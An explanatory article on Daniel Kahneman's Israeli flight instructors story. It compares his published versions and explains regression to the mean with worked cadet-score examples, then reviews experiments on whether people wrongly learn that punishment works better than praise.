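# The Israeli flight instructors story: regression to the mean and beliefs about praise and punishment

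## What did the flight instructors say, and how has the story been told?

The Israeli flight instructors story is an anecdote about praise, criticism and chance that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) told in print between 1972 and 2011. Kahneman taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and later at Princeton, and won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his research with Amos Tversky (1937–1996) on judgment and choice. Statistics teachers use the story to introduce regression to the mean. Writers on management and education use it when arguing over whether to praise or criticise people.

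In the best-known version, Kahneman gives a talk telling flight instructors that praise does more than punishment to help people learn a skill. When he finishes, one of the most seasoned instructors objects. *Quotation* (2012), a reminiscence by Kahneman that the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* reprinted from a Nobel Foundation volume, gives the fullest wording of the objection. The instructor conceded that positive reinforcement might be good for the birds, but not that it was best for flight cadets. He said he had often praised cadets for clean aerobatic manoeuvres and often screamed at them for bad ones, and that their next attempt was generally worse after praise and better after screaming. He asked Kahneman to stop telling instructors that "reinforcement works and punishment does not", because in his experience the opposite was true.

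Kahneman accepted the instructor's observation but rejected his explanation. A cadet will probably fly worse after an unusually good attempt and better after an unusually bad one, even if the instructor says nothing. Kahneman demonstrated this on the spot by having the audience toss coins at a target.

Praise here means a pleasant response to a good performance, and criticism means an unpleasant response to a bad one. Kahneman and the instructor both borrowed the words "reinforcement" and "punishment" from learning theory, where positive reinforcement strictly means a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely, and punishment means one that makes it less likely. Reinforcement in that sense works by definition, so nobody could complain that it doesn't. The instructor was plainly talking about kind words and shouting.

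Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by one nearer the average. It occurs whenever successive results are imperfectly correlated, meaning that one only partly predicts the next. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who will on average get less extreme marks in the final although they have not become less able. The regression fallacy is the mistake of attributing this change to something that somebody did in between. If Kahneman was right, the instructor committed the fallacy twice, by blaming his praise for the bad second attempts and crediting his shouting for the good ones.

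### The four main tellings

Kahneman published the story in at least four versions, two of them with Tversky, and they do not agree on what happened.

The story first appeared in print in October 1972, in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), a research bulletin of the Oregon Research Institute. The same account appeared under the same title in *Psychological Review* in July 1973, where Kahneman and Tversky (1973) presented it as an exercise they had set for graduate students in psychology. The instructors in a flight school had adopted "a policy of consistent positive reinforcement recommended by psychologists" and praised each successful manoeuvre. After some experience with the policy, they complained that, contrary to psychological doctrine, high praise for good execution of complex manoeuvres typically made the next try worse. Kahneman and Tversky asked the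 students how the psychologist should reply.

This version has no lecture, no screaming and no single objector, and it leaves out the flight school's country. The instructors complain only about praise. Punishment comes up afterwards, when Kahneman and Tversky comment that people normally reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, so regression misleads them about the effects of both reward and punishment.

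A year later, Tversky and Kahneman told the story again in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (*Science*, 1974). In a discussion of flight training, experienced instructors say that the next landing is usually worse after praise for a very smooth one and better after harsh criticism of a rough one. They conclude that verbal rewards harm learning and verbal punishments help it. This version omits the policy of constant praise and adds the instructors' remark about criticism.

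The talk and the objector first appear in Kahneman's Nobel reminiscence. He repeated that version, with small changes, in his popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where the scene takes place in the Israeli Air Force and the instructor screams into the cadet's earphone.

| Telling | Who spoke | What the instructors had done | Manoeuvre | Did they mention criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
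| Kahneman and Tversky, 1973 | The instructors of a flight school, as a group | Praised each successful manoeuvre, on psychologists' advice | "Complex maneuvers" | No |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | Experienced instructors, in a discussion | Praised very smooth landings and harshly criticised rough ones | Landings | Yes |
| Kahneman, Nobel reminiscence | One seasoned instructor, after Kahneman's talk | Praised clean execution and screamed at bad execution | Aerobatics | Yes |
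| Kahneman, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 2011 | One seasoned instructor, after Kahneman's talk | Praised clean execution and screamed into cadets' earphones at bad execution | Aerobatics | Yes |

The change of manoeuvre is trivial, but the order of events is harder to reconcile. In the 1973 version, the psychologists give their advice, the instructors train under the new policy for a period, and then they complain. In the later versions, the instructor objects within minutes of hearing the advice, drawing on years of praising and shouting as he saw fit. Both accounts could be true of one flight school if its instructors had tried a praise policy before Kahneman's talk. Alternatively, Kahneman and Tversky may have shortened the episode in 1972 to make a problem for students, or two conversations may have merged in Kahneman's memory over the following thirty years. The four versions are not enough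 to tell which explanation is right.

### Where the Nobel version appeared

Writers often cite Kahneman's prize lecture as the source of the Nobel version, but the lecture's written text doesn't mention flight instructors. Kahneman gave the lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, at Stockholm University on 8 December 2002 (Kahneman, 2002). A Spanish academy reprinted the text with the Nobel Foundation's permission as Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2012). It covers intuition, the framing of choices, attitudes to gains and losses, and rules of thumb in judgment, and it takes one of its experiments from the 1973 paper.

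The mix-up probably arose because the lecture and the reminiscence carry the same credit line, to *Les Prix Nobel*, the yearbook that the Nobel Foundation published in 2003. Laureates also write an account of their lives for the Foundation, and catalogues of the Nobel papers list Kahneman's separately, as *Autobiography* (2003). It opens with his birth in Tel Aviv and his family's life in France. A first-person memory of "the most satisfying Eureka experience of my career" fits there better than in a survey of research, and the written lecture does not contain it, so the autobiographical essay is the right source to cite. Kahneman may also have told the story aloud in Stockholm, because he based the written lecture on the spoken one rather than transcribing it.

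### When it happened

Kahneman gave no year for the episode in any of the four tellings. The research bulletin gives a latest possible date of October 1972. The best source for the earliest date is *Daniel Kahneman psychologist who transformed economic thinking*, a biographical article from the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education body. According to the article, Kahneman returned to Israel from the United States in 1961, joined the psychology department of the Hebrew University, and did practical work outside the department with agricultural advisers to immigrants and instructors at the air force flight school. The article places this work before the next change in his career, in 1968, so the exchange most probably took place between 1961 and 1968. Some secondary accounts give a date in the mid-1960s, which fits that range but is an estimate.

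This also means that several years passed before Kahneman and Tversky first printed the story, and about four decades before Kahneman wrote the version people now quote.

### What kind of evidence it is

The story is a recollection. Kahneman and Tversky called it a "true story" and said that the problem had arisen in the experience of one of them, but they offered no other documentation. They did not say how many instructors had complained or how many cadets those instructors had taught, and they printed no grades for successive manoeuvres. They gave more evidence elsewhere in the paper. For the Israeli army's officer selection board, for instance, they reported more than 200 cases in which assessors had predicted a candidate's final grade at officer school, and compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the actual grades. They had no comparable data for the flight school,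 so readers can't tell from the published versions whether the cadets' flying got worse after praise, or by how much.

The story relies on Kahneman's memory of what the instructor said and on the instructor's memory of what his cadets had done. The instructor's words ("on many occasions", "in general") suggest that he had a strong impression but had not kept a tally. Some of the graduate students who saw the problem in the early 1970s wondered whether the instructors' impressions were biased. That doubt is reasonable, because an instructor who already believes in shouting may well remember the cadets who improved after it better than the ones who did not.

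The instructor's quoted words also deserve some caution, because they differ between versions. In the Nobel version he says that he screamed at cadets, and he speaks of "reinforcement". In the book he says that he screamed into a cadet's earphone, and he speaks of "reward". Neither version can be a transcript. Kahneman was reconstructing the gist of a remark from long before, as anyone would, and polishing it a little for the page.

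Even so, it is entirely believable that an experienced flying instructor held this view and said so to a visiting psychologist. But the recollection doesn't show how common the view was among instructors, and the differences between versions make that harder to judge, since the complaint comes from a group of instructors in the 1973 and 1974 versions and from one man in the later ones.

### How retellings changed it

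Other people's versions differ more from the original. A course page at Duke University calls the episode "a study", which suggests that somebody collected data on the cadets, but the story reports an instructor's impression. The error is easy to make because Kahneman and Tversky first published the story in a research paper full of real studies.

A more serious distortion is to cite the story as evidence that praise works. Carondelet High School's *The Carrot Wins!*, an article for teachers, says that Israeli Air Force pilots learn better and faster when praised for achievement than when criticized for failure, and that *Thinking, Fast and Slow* proves this "beyond a shadow of a doubt". Kahneman did believe that rewarding improvement works better than punishing mistakes, and he told the instructors so. But in the book he based that claim on research with pigeons, rats, humans and other animals,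 not on the cadets. If regression to the mean explains why the cadets got worse after praise and better after shouting, neither the instructor nor a supporter of praise can use those changes as evidence about the effects of praise or shouting.

Other retellings distort the story less. According to *Daniel Kahneman was a master of teasing questions*, an article about his life and work, Kahneman once explained regression to the mean to Israeli flight instructors. He did, but in his own account he had come to talk about praise and saw the connection to regression only when someone in the audience objected. The web page *Motivated by Screaming* seems to have joined the opening of the Nobel version to sentences from the book, so a reader who quotes from it would be quoting a text that Kahneman never published in that form.

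### Whether the differences matter

The differences between versions of the story mostly do not matter to the statistical argument. The argument depends on instructors having praised or criticised cadets according to how well they had just flown, and then judged the effect by the very next attempt. It also depends on flying varying from one attempt to the next for reasons other than skill. Kahneman and Tversky added that progress between successive manoeuvres must be slow, since a cadet who was learning very fast might follow a good attempt with a better one. A landing meets these conditions as well as a loop does, and the number of instructors who noticed the pattern does not affect the argument.

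Two of the differences do have some bearing on the usual moral, however. The 1973 version supports only half of it, because the instructors complain that praise backfires but don't claim that shouting works. Examples of people concluding from experience that shouting works appear only from the 1974 article onward.

The praise policy of 1973 also raises the question, absent from the later versions, of whether cadets trained under it finished the course as worse pilots. Instructors who had taught both ways could compare the cadets they trained before the change with those they trained after it. If they had reported that the later cadets were worse, regression from one manoeuvre to the next would not have explained it, and the psychologists would have had to take the complaint seriously as evidence against their advice. But the instructors reported only a decline on the next try. That decline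 should be small if they praised every successful manoeuvre, because many of those would have been close to the cadet's average already. It should be larger after the "high praise" that they presumably kept for the best flying. Its size depends on how closely one attempt predicts the next.

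## Why would cadets do worse after praise and better after criticism if neither had any effect?

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman described answering the instructor with a demonstration. He chalked a target on the floor and asked every officer in the room to turn his back to it and throw two coins at it, one right after the other. The group measured how far each coin landed from the target and wrote the distances on the blackboard, listing the officers from best to worst on their first throw. Most of the officers near the top had done worse on their second throw, and most of those near the bottom had done better.

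The officers received no praise, criticism or other feedback between the two throws, as Kahneman noted in his Nobel reminiscence, so they could not have grown complacent after a good first throw or tried harder after a bad one. Kahneman did not publish the distances or say how many officers took part, but anyone can check the result by repeating the exercise with a roomful of people. Where a coin lands when someone throws it behind their back is mostly luck. Ranking the officers by their first throw put the lucky throws at the top and the unlucky ones at the bottom, but luck on the first throw had no effect on the second.

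Flying depends far more on skill than this does, but we can check whether the same reasoning works for a trained cadet by giving his manoeuvres invented marks.

### A cadet who averages 70

Suppose that a cadet's scores on a manoeuvre are normally distributed, with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10. His skill is not changing, and his attempts are independent, so a good attempt doesn't make the next one any more or less likely to be above his average. The instructor praises any attempt that scores above 80, criticises any below 60 and says nothing about the rest, but his comments have no effect on the cadet's performance.

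The instructor praises about 16% of the attempts, and those average about 85.3. He criticizes about another 16%, which average about 54.7. In both cases the next attempt averages 70, because the cadet's expected mark is 70 on every attempt, whatever the instructor says. So the cadet's marks fall by about 15 points after praise and rise by about 15 after criticism.

After a mark of exactly 80, the cadet's next attempt has an 84% chance of being worse, and the chance is greater after higher marks. Across all the attempts that earn praise, it averages about 92%, and the chance of an improvement after criticism is the same. In a hundred attempts, the instructor would comment on about 32, and about 29 of those would seem to confirm that praise harms performance and criticism improves it.

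This happens partly because the instructor comments only on the best and worst attempts. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, explains that the effect becomes more noticeable when people follow up only cases they chose based on a first measurement. If the instructor had commented on attempts at random, the marks before and after his comments would both have averaged 70.

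The cadet's skill does not protect him from regression, because the 70 already reflects his skill, and he can't count on repeating the 15 points above it. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains the flight instructors' experience this way and gives a real example from baseball. Of the ten players with the highest batting averages in 1998, seven had lower averages in 1999. The ten had been lucky as well as good in 1998. They fell by 33 points on average (a point is a thousandth), but most of them were still good enough to have an excellent year.

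The pattern also appears backwards in time. In the example, the attempt *before* a praised one averages 70 too, and praise cannot have spoiled an attempt the cadet had already made. Kahneman made the same point about golfers, noting that those who play best on the second day of a tournament mostly did worse on the first.

Suppose instead that praise adds 3 points to the next attempt and criticism takes 3 away. The next attempt averages 73 after praise and 67 after criticism, so the instructor would do better to praise. But marks still fall by about 12 points after praise, from 85.3 to 73, and rise by about 12 after criticism, from 54.7 to 67. Cadets still do worse after about 87% of praised attempts. If the instructor judges his comments by what happens next, he will wrongly conclude that praise hurts performance and criticism improves it.

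The same pattern appears when cadets improve with practice. If praise and criticism again have no effect, but the cadet gains 2 points with each attempt, the next attempt averages 72 in both cases. The fall after praise shrinks to about 13 points, and the rise after criticism grows to about 17. Criticism then looks even more effective, because the instructor credits it with progress the cadet would have made anyway.

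### The general rule

All three versions of the example follow from one rule, which holds when marks are equally spread out on both attempts:

expected change = learning + effect of feedback − (1 − ρ) × (score − mean)

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts. It ranges from 0, when one attempt doesn't help predict the next, to 1, when it predicts the next perfectly. The last term is regression to the mean. In the example ρ is 0, so the cadet can expect to lose his entire 15-point advantage.

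Trochim, in *Regression to the Mean*, a page in an online research methods handbook, expresses the same term as a percentage, 100(1 − ρ). Scores regress half of the way to the mean when the correlation is 0.5, and 80% of the way when it is 0.2. Trochim also gives an example that includes learning. A group averages 30 on a test, while the whole population averages 50. Everyone then gains 15 points from learning, and the correlation between the first and second tests is 0.5. The group averages 55 on the second test. Of the 25-point rise, 15 points come from learning and 10 from regression.

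How badly regression misleads an instructor therefore depends on how erratic the flying is. The table applies the rule to attempts averaging 85.3 by a cadet who is not learning and whose own average is 70.

| Correlation between attempts (ρ) | Change after praise that has no effect | Change after praise that adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.3 | −12.3 |
| 0.5 | −7.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.8 | −3.1 | about 0 |
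| 0.9 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

With a correlation of 0.8, regression almost exactly cancels the benefit of the praise, and the instructor sees almost no change. With a correlation of 0.9, he sees a small improvement and correctly concludes that praise helps. Regression makes helpful praise look harmful only if the real benefit is small compared with the luck in a good attempt.

Kahneman and Tversky's two conditions from 1973 both appear in this rule. Imperfect reliability means that ρ is below 1, and slow progress keeps the learning term small. In the example, a cadet's marks would fall, on average, after praise unless he improved by more than 15 points per attempt. Even then, regression would make him improve less after good attempts than after bad ones, but instructors would have no drop in marks to complain about.

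The argument also requires the marks to be equally spread on both attempts. If they are more spread out on the second, a high scorer can keep his lead in points even though the correlation is imperfect. With a correlation of 0.5 and twice the spread, the average lead would not shrink. Such an increase in spread is unlikely between two loops on the same afternoon, but it could happen over a whole course as strong cadets pull away from weak ones.

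### Whose average, and how long a good day lasts

The example followed one cadet, so his marks regressed to his own average. An instructor who doesn't know each cadet's average may have to use the class average instead. Suppose the cadets' own averages are spread around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and each cadet's attempts vary around his own average as before. Lasting differences in skill now account for half of the variation in marks, so the correlation between attempts across the class is 0.5. If a cadet whom the instructor has never seen scores 90, the best guess for his next attempt is 80, halfway between his mark and the class average.

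The best guess for the next score of a cadet who just scored 90 is an average over different kinds of cadet. One who usually scores 90 will probably do about as well again, while one who usually scores 70 can expect to drop 20 points. A strong cadet who averages 85 and scores 82 has flown slightly below his own standard, so if the instructor praises everything above 80, this cadet will be praised and will probably then improve. An instructor who praises only flying that is unusually good for the particular cadet is arguably paying closer attention than one who applies a fixed standard to everybody, but he will see more cadets do worse after praise.

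When marks consist of a fixed skill plus fresh luck each time, a group chosen for its first score regresses once and then stops. The cadets who scored 90 average 80 on their second attempt, and also on their third and fourth. Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980) showed in *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change* that high scorers generally don't keep moving closer to the average with every further attempt. A cadet who scores 90 and then 70 can even be expected to move away from the class average of 70. The best guess for his third mark is about 77, because the first two together suggest that he is better than an average cadet.

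Luck can persist, however, because a cadet may be tired, confident or flying in still air for several attempts in a row. Such good and bad days raise the correlation between neighbouring attempts and so weaken regression on the next one. Suppose this correlation is 0.8 and the advantage of a good day fades by a fifth with each attempt. After a praised attempt at 85.3, the cadet who averages 70 can expect about 82, then 80, then 78. Nesselroade and colleagues found this continuing decline in models where the correlation weakens as attempts get further apart.

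So how much regression the instructor saw would depend partly on how soon cadets repeated the manoeuvre. The benefit of a good day might carry over to an attempt a few minutes later and hide much of the regression, but little of that benefit would remain the following week. The instructor said only that cadets did worse "when they try it again", which could mean either.

### Was the instructor wrong about praise?

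Kahneman wrote that the instructor's inference about reward and punishment was "completely off the mark". He was right that the inference was flawed, but its conclusion could still be true. The coin throwers received no feedback, so their results show that the pattern can arise without it, but not how feedback affected the cadets.

Kahneman was more careful about a similar case in the same chapter. While watching Olympic ski jumping, he heard a commentator predict that a jumper with a great first jump would be tense and do worse on his second, and that one with a bad first jump would relax and do better. Kahneman allowed that this story "could even be true", and that measuring the athletes' pulses might support it, but he objected that the change between jumps could be explained without it. Similarly, regression is enough to explain what the flight instructor saw, but it hasn't been proven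 to be the explanation. Praise may also have made some cadets careless, and screaming may have made others concentrate.

Lane goes a little too far in writing that the luck disappears "after the praise but not because of it", since nobody measured the effect of the praise. The same chapter handles a drug study better. Researchers gave propranolol to 25 students who had done worse on the SAT, an American college admission test, than their other results suggested. On a retest, their scores rose by an average of 120 points, compared with the 38 expected from retaking the test alone. Students chosen in this way had probably been unlucky the first time, so some of the extra rise was regression. Lane concludes only that the study can't show whether the drug worked.

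Even good records of the cadets' marks might not have settled whether praise helped. Suppose the flight school had graded every attempt and found that marks fell by an average of 12 points after praise, from 85.3 to about 73. If attempts are independent, praise added 3 points, and the psychologist was right. If their correlation is 0.2, praise had no effect, and neither the psychologist nor the instructor was right. If it is 0.5, praise lowered marks by about 4.6 points, and the instructor was right.

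To choose between these, we need to know what the correlation would have been without feedback. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction at all* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) makes this argument about biology, where researchers often ask whether animals that start with low scores respond more to a treatment. The answer depends on repeatability, the share of the variation in single measurements that comes from real differences between individuals. In the paper's blood-pressure example, repeatability is about 0.69, so a person who measures 10 points above average should measure about 3 points lower the next time, relative to everyone else, even if the treatment affects everybody alike. Two measurements per individual are not enough to work out the repeatability.

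If the flight instructors always praised the best attempts and criticised the worst, the correlation between attempts would also reflect any effects of their comments. Praise that made cadets careless and criticism that made them concentrate would both push marks toward the middle, and so lower the correlation. A low correlation could then look like evidence of luck even though the instructors' comments had caused part of it.

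Looking at the next mark instead of the change doesn't solve the problem either. It would have worked for the single cadet, who averaged 73 after praise and 67 after criticism when praise really helped. But in a class of mixed ability, the strong cadets get most of the praise, and their next attempts would be better than those of the criticised cadets even if the comments had no effect. This comparison would therefore make praise look more effective than it is, just as the instructor's comparison did for shouting.

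To separate the effect of the comments from regression, the instructors would need a comparison group of equally good or bad attempts, by similar cadets, on which they made no comment. In the version of the example where praise adds 3 points, marks would fall by about 15 points after a good attempt that received no comment and by about 12 after one that was praised. The 3-point difference is the effect of the praise. No published version of the story mentions such a comparison.

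## Do people draw the instructors' conclusion when they are tested?

Kahneman drew a lesson from the exchange that applied well beyond flying. Because people tend to reward good performances and punish bad ones, regression leaves them, as he wrote in his Nobel reminiscence, "statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them". In 1973 he and Tversky had called this a "lifetime schedule", adapting psychologists' word for the rule by which an experimenter rewards an animal. Kahneman later called it a "perverse contingency".

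The statistical part of this perverse feedback claim is that regression produces a misleading pattern, which the coin throwers and the cadet who averages 70 both illustrate. The psychological part is that people who experience this pattern come to believe that punishment works and praise doesn't. Arithmetic can't establish that people form this belief, because they might notice that performers drift back to their usual level and allow for it. They might also get their views on punishment from their own parents and teachers rather than from what happens after they shout.

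### What the graduate students answered

Kahneman and Tversky first tested this by giving the flight school problem to psychology graduate students. None of the students who answered it suggested regression. Some doubted the instructors' impressions, some proposed that verbal reinforcement might not work on pilots, and others proposed that it could make pilots overconfident.

Of these answers, only overconfidence explains why a pilot would get worse after praise. If praise had no effect, pilots would have no reason to fly worse after it unless they were going to do so anyway. Students who said praise had no effect were close to the regression explanation but did not reach it. Kahneman and Tversky did not say how many students gave each answer or how many tried the problem.

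The result is striking, but it bears on only part of the psychological claim. The students had not watched any cadets. They read a complaint that already blamed the praise and were asked how to reply to it, which is not quite the same as being asked what had caused the decline. The problem also did not involve punishment. The answers therefore show that people with statistical training can fail to think of regression when it matters, but not that anyone who praises and punishes for long enough will end up believing in punishment.

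### Why people overlook regression

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the failure to representativeness, their term for the habit of predicting whichever outcome most resembles the evidence. A superb loop looks like the work of a superb pilot, so people naturally predict another superb loop. How reliably one loop indicates a pilot's skill does not affect the resemblance, so people ignore it when they make the prediction.

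One of their experiments tested this in a situation close to the cadets'. Three groups predicted the grade point averages of ten imaginary students, each from a single percentile score. The first group, of 32 people, saw the student's percentile rank on grade point average itself, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second group, of 37, believed the score came from a test of "mental concentration". Kahneman and Tversky warned this group that the same person could score quite differently on different days, depending on mood and sleep. The third group, of 35, believed the score came from a test of sense of humour, which predicted grades only loosely.

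People who allow for unreliable evidence should make less extreme predictions from it. The second group had just read that the score depended on how well the student had slept, but they treated it as if it were the student's grades. Their predictions had a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points, against 0.91 in the group that was only converting scales, and the difference was not statistically significant. The humour group made less extreme predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.69, but Kahneman and Tversky calculated that these still implied a correlation of about 0.70 between humour and grades, which they considered too high.

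So people make some allowance for regression when the evidence and the outcome seem to concern different traits. They make almost none when both seem to measure the same thing, as when a flight instructor watches one loop and then another. Ruth Beyth found the same with judgments of trainee teachers, in a master's thesis that Kahneman and Tversky summarised. Students in a statistics course at the Hebrew University read descriptions of single practice lessons by the trainees. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings.

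Kahneman and Tversky reported that people are most confident when they predict outstanding success, and more confident when they predict utter failure than when they predict a middling result. Regression is most likely to prove these extreme predictions wrong. An instructor who has just seen the best loop of the month would then be especially confident of another good one, and especially inclined to look for a reason when it doesn't come.

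This explains why people fail to expect regression, but the instructors did notice it and were wrong only about its cause. Kahneman and Tversky treated this as a further error, in which people notice regression, take it for a systematic change and invent a cause for it. Their examples came from researchers in the social sciences. Some had offered theories of why exceptionally successful businesses later decline. Others had explained why training in reading facial expressions helped the trainees who had scored worst beforehand and harmed those who had scored best, much as the instructors had credited shouting with improvement and blamed praise for decline.

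Kahneman and Tversky answered such theories with a point of logic. When both sets of scores are equally spread, regression is the same thing as imperfect correlation, so explaining regression means explaining why the correlation is imperfect. The correlation between one loop and the next might be imperfect because of gusts, fatigue and small errors of timing. The instructors were in effect asking why a cadet's attempts are not all identical, which is a strange question.

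A false explanation can also be hard to give up. In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), quoted in *Statistical Regression* (Crabtree, 2017), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich uses the example of medical treatment, which people usually seek when they feel worst and are likely to improve anyway. If they recover, they credit the treatment. If they stay the same, they think it stopped the decline. If they get worse, they may decide that the dose was too small or came too late. An instructor could defend shouting in the same way, by deciding that he hadn't shouted loudly enough at a cadet who still flies badly.

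Kahneman and Tversky's prediction experiments have a weakness as an explanation of what instructors believe, which the two came close to pointing out themselves. Their participants made only a few predictions and never learned the outcomes. In older experiments, people who made many predictions and saw each result instead varied their predictions for the same evidence, so that the predictions as a whole roughly reproduced the scatter of the real outcomes. An instructor sees the next loop within minutes and goes on seeing loops for years. This feedback may well have taught him how much cadets vary. He could know that without knowing why they vary, so he could still be wrong about the causes even if he no longer made the error in prediction.

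### Does statistical training help?

Kahneman and Tversky thought that studying regression did little by itself to help people recognise it. The graduate students had "undoubtedly" studied it thoroughly, they wrote, but failed to recognise it outside the textbook example of fathers' and sons' heights. They were also discouraged by the experienced assessors on the Israeli army's selection board, who all knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and the actual results at only 0.20 to 0.40. The assessors still predicted top grades as often as officer school awarded them, which would make sense only if they could predict the results almost perfectly.

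The same graduate students also answered a question about intelligence tests. A randomly chosen person scores 140, and the score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The students had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true score. Since the average IQ is 100, somebody who scores 140 has more likely had good luck than bad, so the range should centre on a lower number. If nine-tenths of the variation in scores came from real differences between people, for example, the best guess would be 136. Of 108 students, 73 centred the range on 140, 11 centred it above 140, and 24 correctly centred it below.

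That is a poor result for people who had taken statistics courses, but 24 out of 108 is much better than none. The wording may explain the difference. The IQ question stated that luck had contributed to the score, whereas the flight school problem described a policy, a complaint and a psychological doctrine, and students had to think of luck themselves.

Richard Nisbett and colleagues proposed in 1983 that people have rough statistical intuitions and use them more readily when the role of chance is obvious, and in fields such as sport, where others around them already talk in statistical terms. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett reported in 1986 that even brief lessons on the law of large numbers led people to reason statistically more often, and better, about everyday problems. This makes Kahneman and Tversky's verdict on training look too harsh. They had no comparison group of people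 without statistical training, so they could show that training had not been enough, but not that it had made no difference. Perhaps untrained people would have done worse still on the IQ question, though nobody could have done worse on the flight school problem.

If Nisbett and colleagues are right, it is hard to think of regression in a flight school. Nobody there regards a good loop as luck. The instructor's job is to find out what the cadet did right or wrong and to say so, which trains him to look for causes. The coins in Kahneman's demonstration made the role of luck obvious, which may be why he thought of using them. He was nevertheless sure that the demonstration would not change what the officers had learned from a lifetime of misleading feedback. He may have been right, but he reported no later check on what they believed.

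### Schaffner's late pupil

The psychologist Paul Schaffner tested the other half of the claim, that people acquire the false belief from experience. He published "Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment" in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1985. He used "specious learning" to mean acquiring false beliefs about reward and punishment from regression effects.

In Gilovich's account of the experiment, which Crabtree also reproduces, participants played a teacher who wanted a pupil to get to school by 8:30. On each of fifteen school days, a computer displayed the pupil's arrival time, between 8:20 and 8:40, and the participant could praise him, reprimand him or make no comment. The pupil was fictitious, and the experimenter had programmed all the arrival times in advance, so the participant could not affect them. Participants praised the pupil when he was early or on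 time and reprimanded him when he was late. Afterwards, 70% concluded that reprimands had worked better than praise.

Suppose that every arrival time between 8:20 and 8:40 was equally likely and that each day was independent of the last. Late arrivals would average 8:35 and early ones 8:25, but the average on the day after either would be 8:30. The pupil would therefore arrive earlier than the day before on three-quarters of the days after a reprimand, and later on three-quarters of the days after praise. Over fifteen days, such a participant would see about five of seven reprimands seem to work and about five of seven rounds of praise seem to backfire.

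The participants could have avoided the illusion without knowing any statistics, by comparing how often the pupil was on time the day after praise and the day after a reprimand. Under the same assumptions, he would be on time on about half the days in each case. This comparison is fair because there was only one pupil and his average never changed, though it would not be fair in a class of mixed ability. But with only fifteen days, the average arrival times after praise and after reprimands could easily differ by three minutes through luck alone. A careful participant would have said that there was no way to tell which worked better, but most drew a definite conclusion.

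Participants could also have tested whether reprimands worked by making no comment on some late arrivals and seeing whether the pupil improved anyway. Those who reprimanded every late arrival never found out. Their choice was reasonable, because their job was to get a boy to school on time, and a teacher who believes that reprimands work will not want to withhold them for the sake of an experiment. But people who use feedback in this ordinary way don't get the evidence they would need to judge it.

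Schaffner's experiment is much better evidence for the perverse feedback claim than the flight school story, because the participants saw the outcomes themselves and their comments were known to have no effect. But the 70% figure doesn't show how many participants favoured reprimands before the first day. People who already thought lateness should be reprimanded might have preferred reprimands after fifteen days of almost any data. To test this, other participants could watch the same arrival times with praise and reprimands assigned at random. Regression would then make neither look more effective. If far fewer of these participants preferred reprimands, the difference would be the share of the original participants who learned their preference from the pattern.

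A verdict on one imaginary pupil, reached after fifteen days, is also different from a lasting belief about people in general. Thousands of such episodes may produce that belief, as Kahneman supposed, but this remains uncertain because people see other evidence too, including how others react to being shouted at.

### Supervisors in the field

In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) used a field experiment to test Kahneman and Tversky's idea that leaders who don't understand regression will falsely learn to prefer punishment. Leaders in the experiment could reward and punish subordinates whose performance was in fact entirely random. The results partly supported the idea.

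Leaders who believed their subordinates had high ability punished them more over time, while their use of rewards stayed about the same. Leaders who believed their subordinates had low ability tended to cut back on rewards and leave punishments unchanged, although this trend was not statistically significant. In both cases the balance shifted towards punishment, as the perverse feedback claim predicts.

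However, regression alone does not explain why the leaders' opinions mattered, because random performance regresses in the same way whoever is watching it. A leader who thinks highly of a subordinate and then sees mixed results may decide that the subordinate is not trying, and punish the lack of effort. A leader who expects little may attribute the good results to luck and see no reason to reward them. Leaders could do either without having concluded that punishment works. So the results of Notz and colleagues fit the claim, but they also fit the simpler idea that people punish those who disappoint them.

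### When people can see a comparison group

The flight instructors had no comparison group, and it is tempting to think that one would have put them right. Research on causal illusions, which are beliefs that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated, gives some reason for doubt. Psychologists in this field measure the relationship between an action and an outcome as a difference between two probabilities:

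Δp = p(outcome, given the action) − p(outcome, given no action)

The cadet in the earlier example averages 70 and ignores comments. The cadet's chance of improving after a bad attempt averages about 92% whether the instructor shouts or says nothing, so Δp is zero. The instructor in the story knew only the probability of improvement after shouting.

In the first of six experiments in *Causal illusions in the classroom* (Double, Chow and colleagues, 2020), 80 American adults recruited online imagined that they were teachers trying out a new method called "Kalavatic teaching". They saw the records of 30 pupils, one at a time. Each pupil had a 50% chance of having had the new method rather than ordinary teaching. Participants guessed whether each pupil had done well or badly in an examination, then saw the result. The new method made no difference to the results. For 41 participants, 20 of the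 30 pupils did well, and for the other 39, only 10 did.

The participants then rated the method on a scale from −100 (harms performance) to 100 (improves it). Those who had seen mostly good results gave it an average of 21, and those who had seen mostly bad results gave it −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in both groups, so many people did not follow the average. But the difference between the groups was significant, and it came only from how common good results were. Double and colleagues call this an outcome density effect. They found it again when the results were marks instead of "high" or "low", and in a sample of real teachers. In another experiment, the new method made results worse, but participants who saw mostly good marks still rated it as effective.

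The participants had also heard in advance that the method was supposed to improve memory and performance. In the first experiment they guessed that 63% of the pupils taught with it would do well, compared with 47% of the others, and this gap was about the same whether good results were common or rare. Some of them evidently kept expecting the method to help throughout the task. Schaffner's participants and the instructor may also have held on to expectations of their own.

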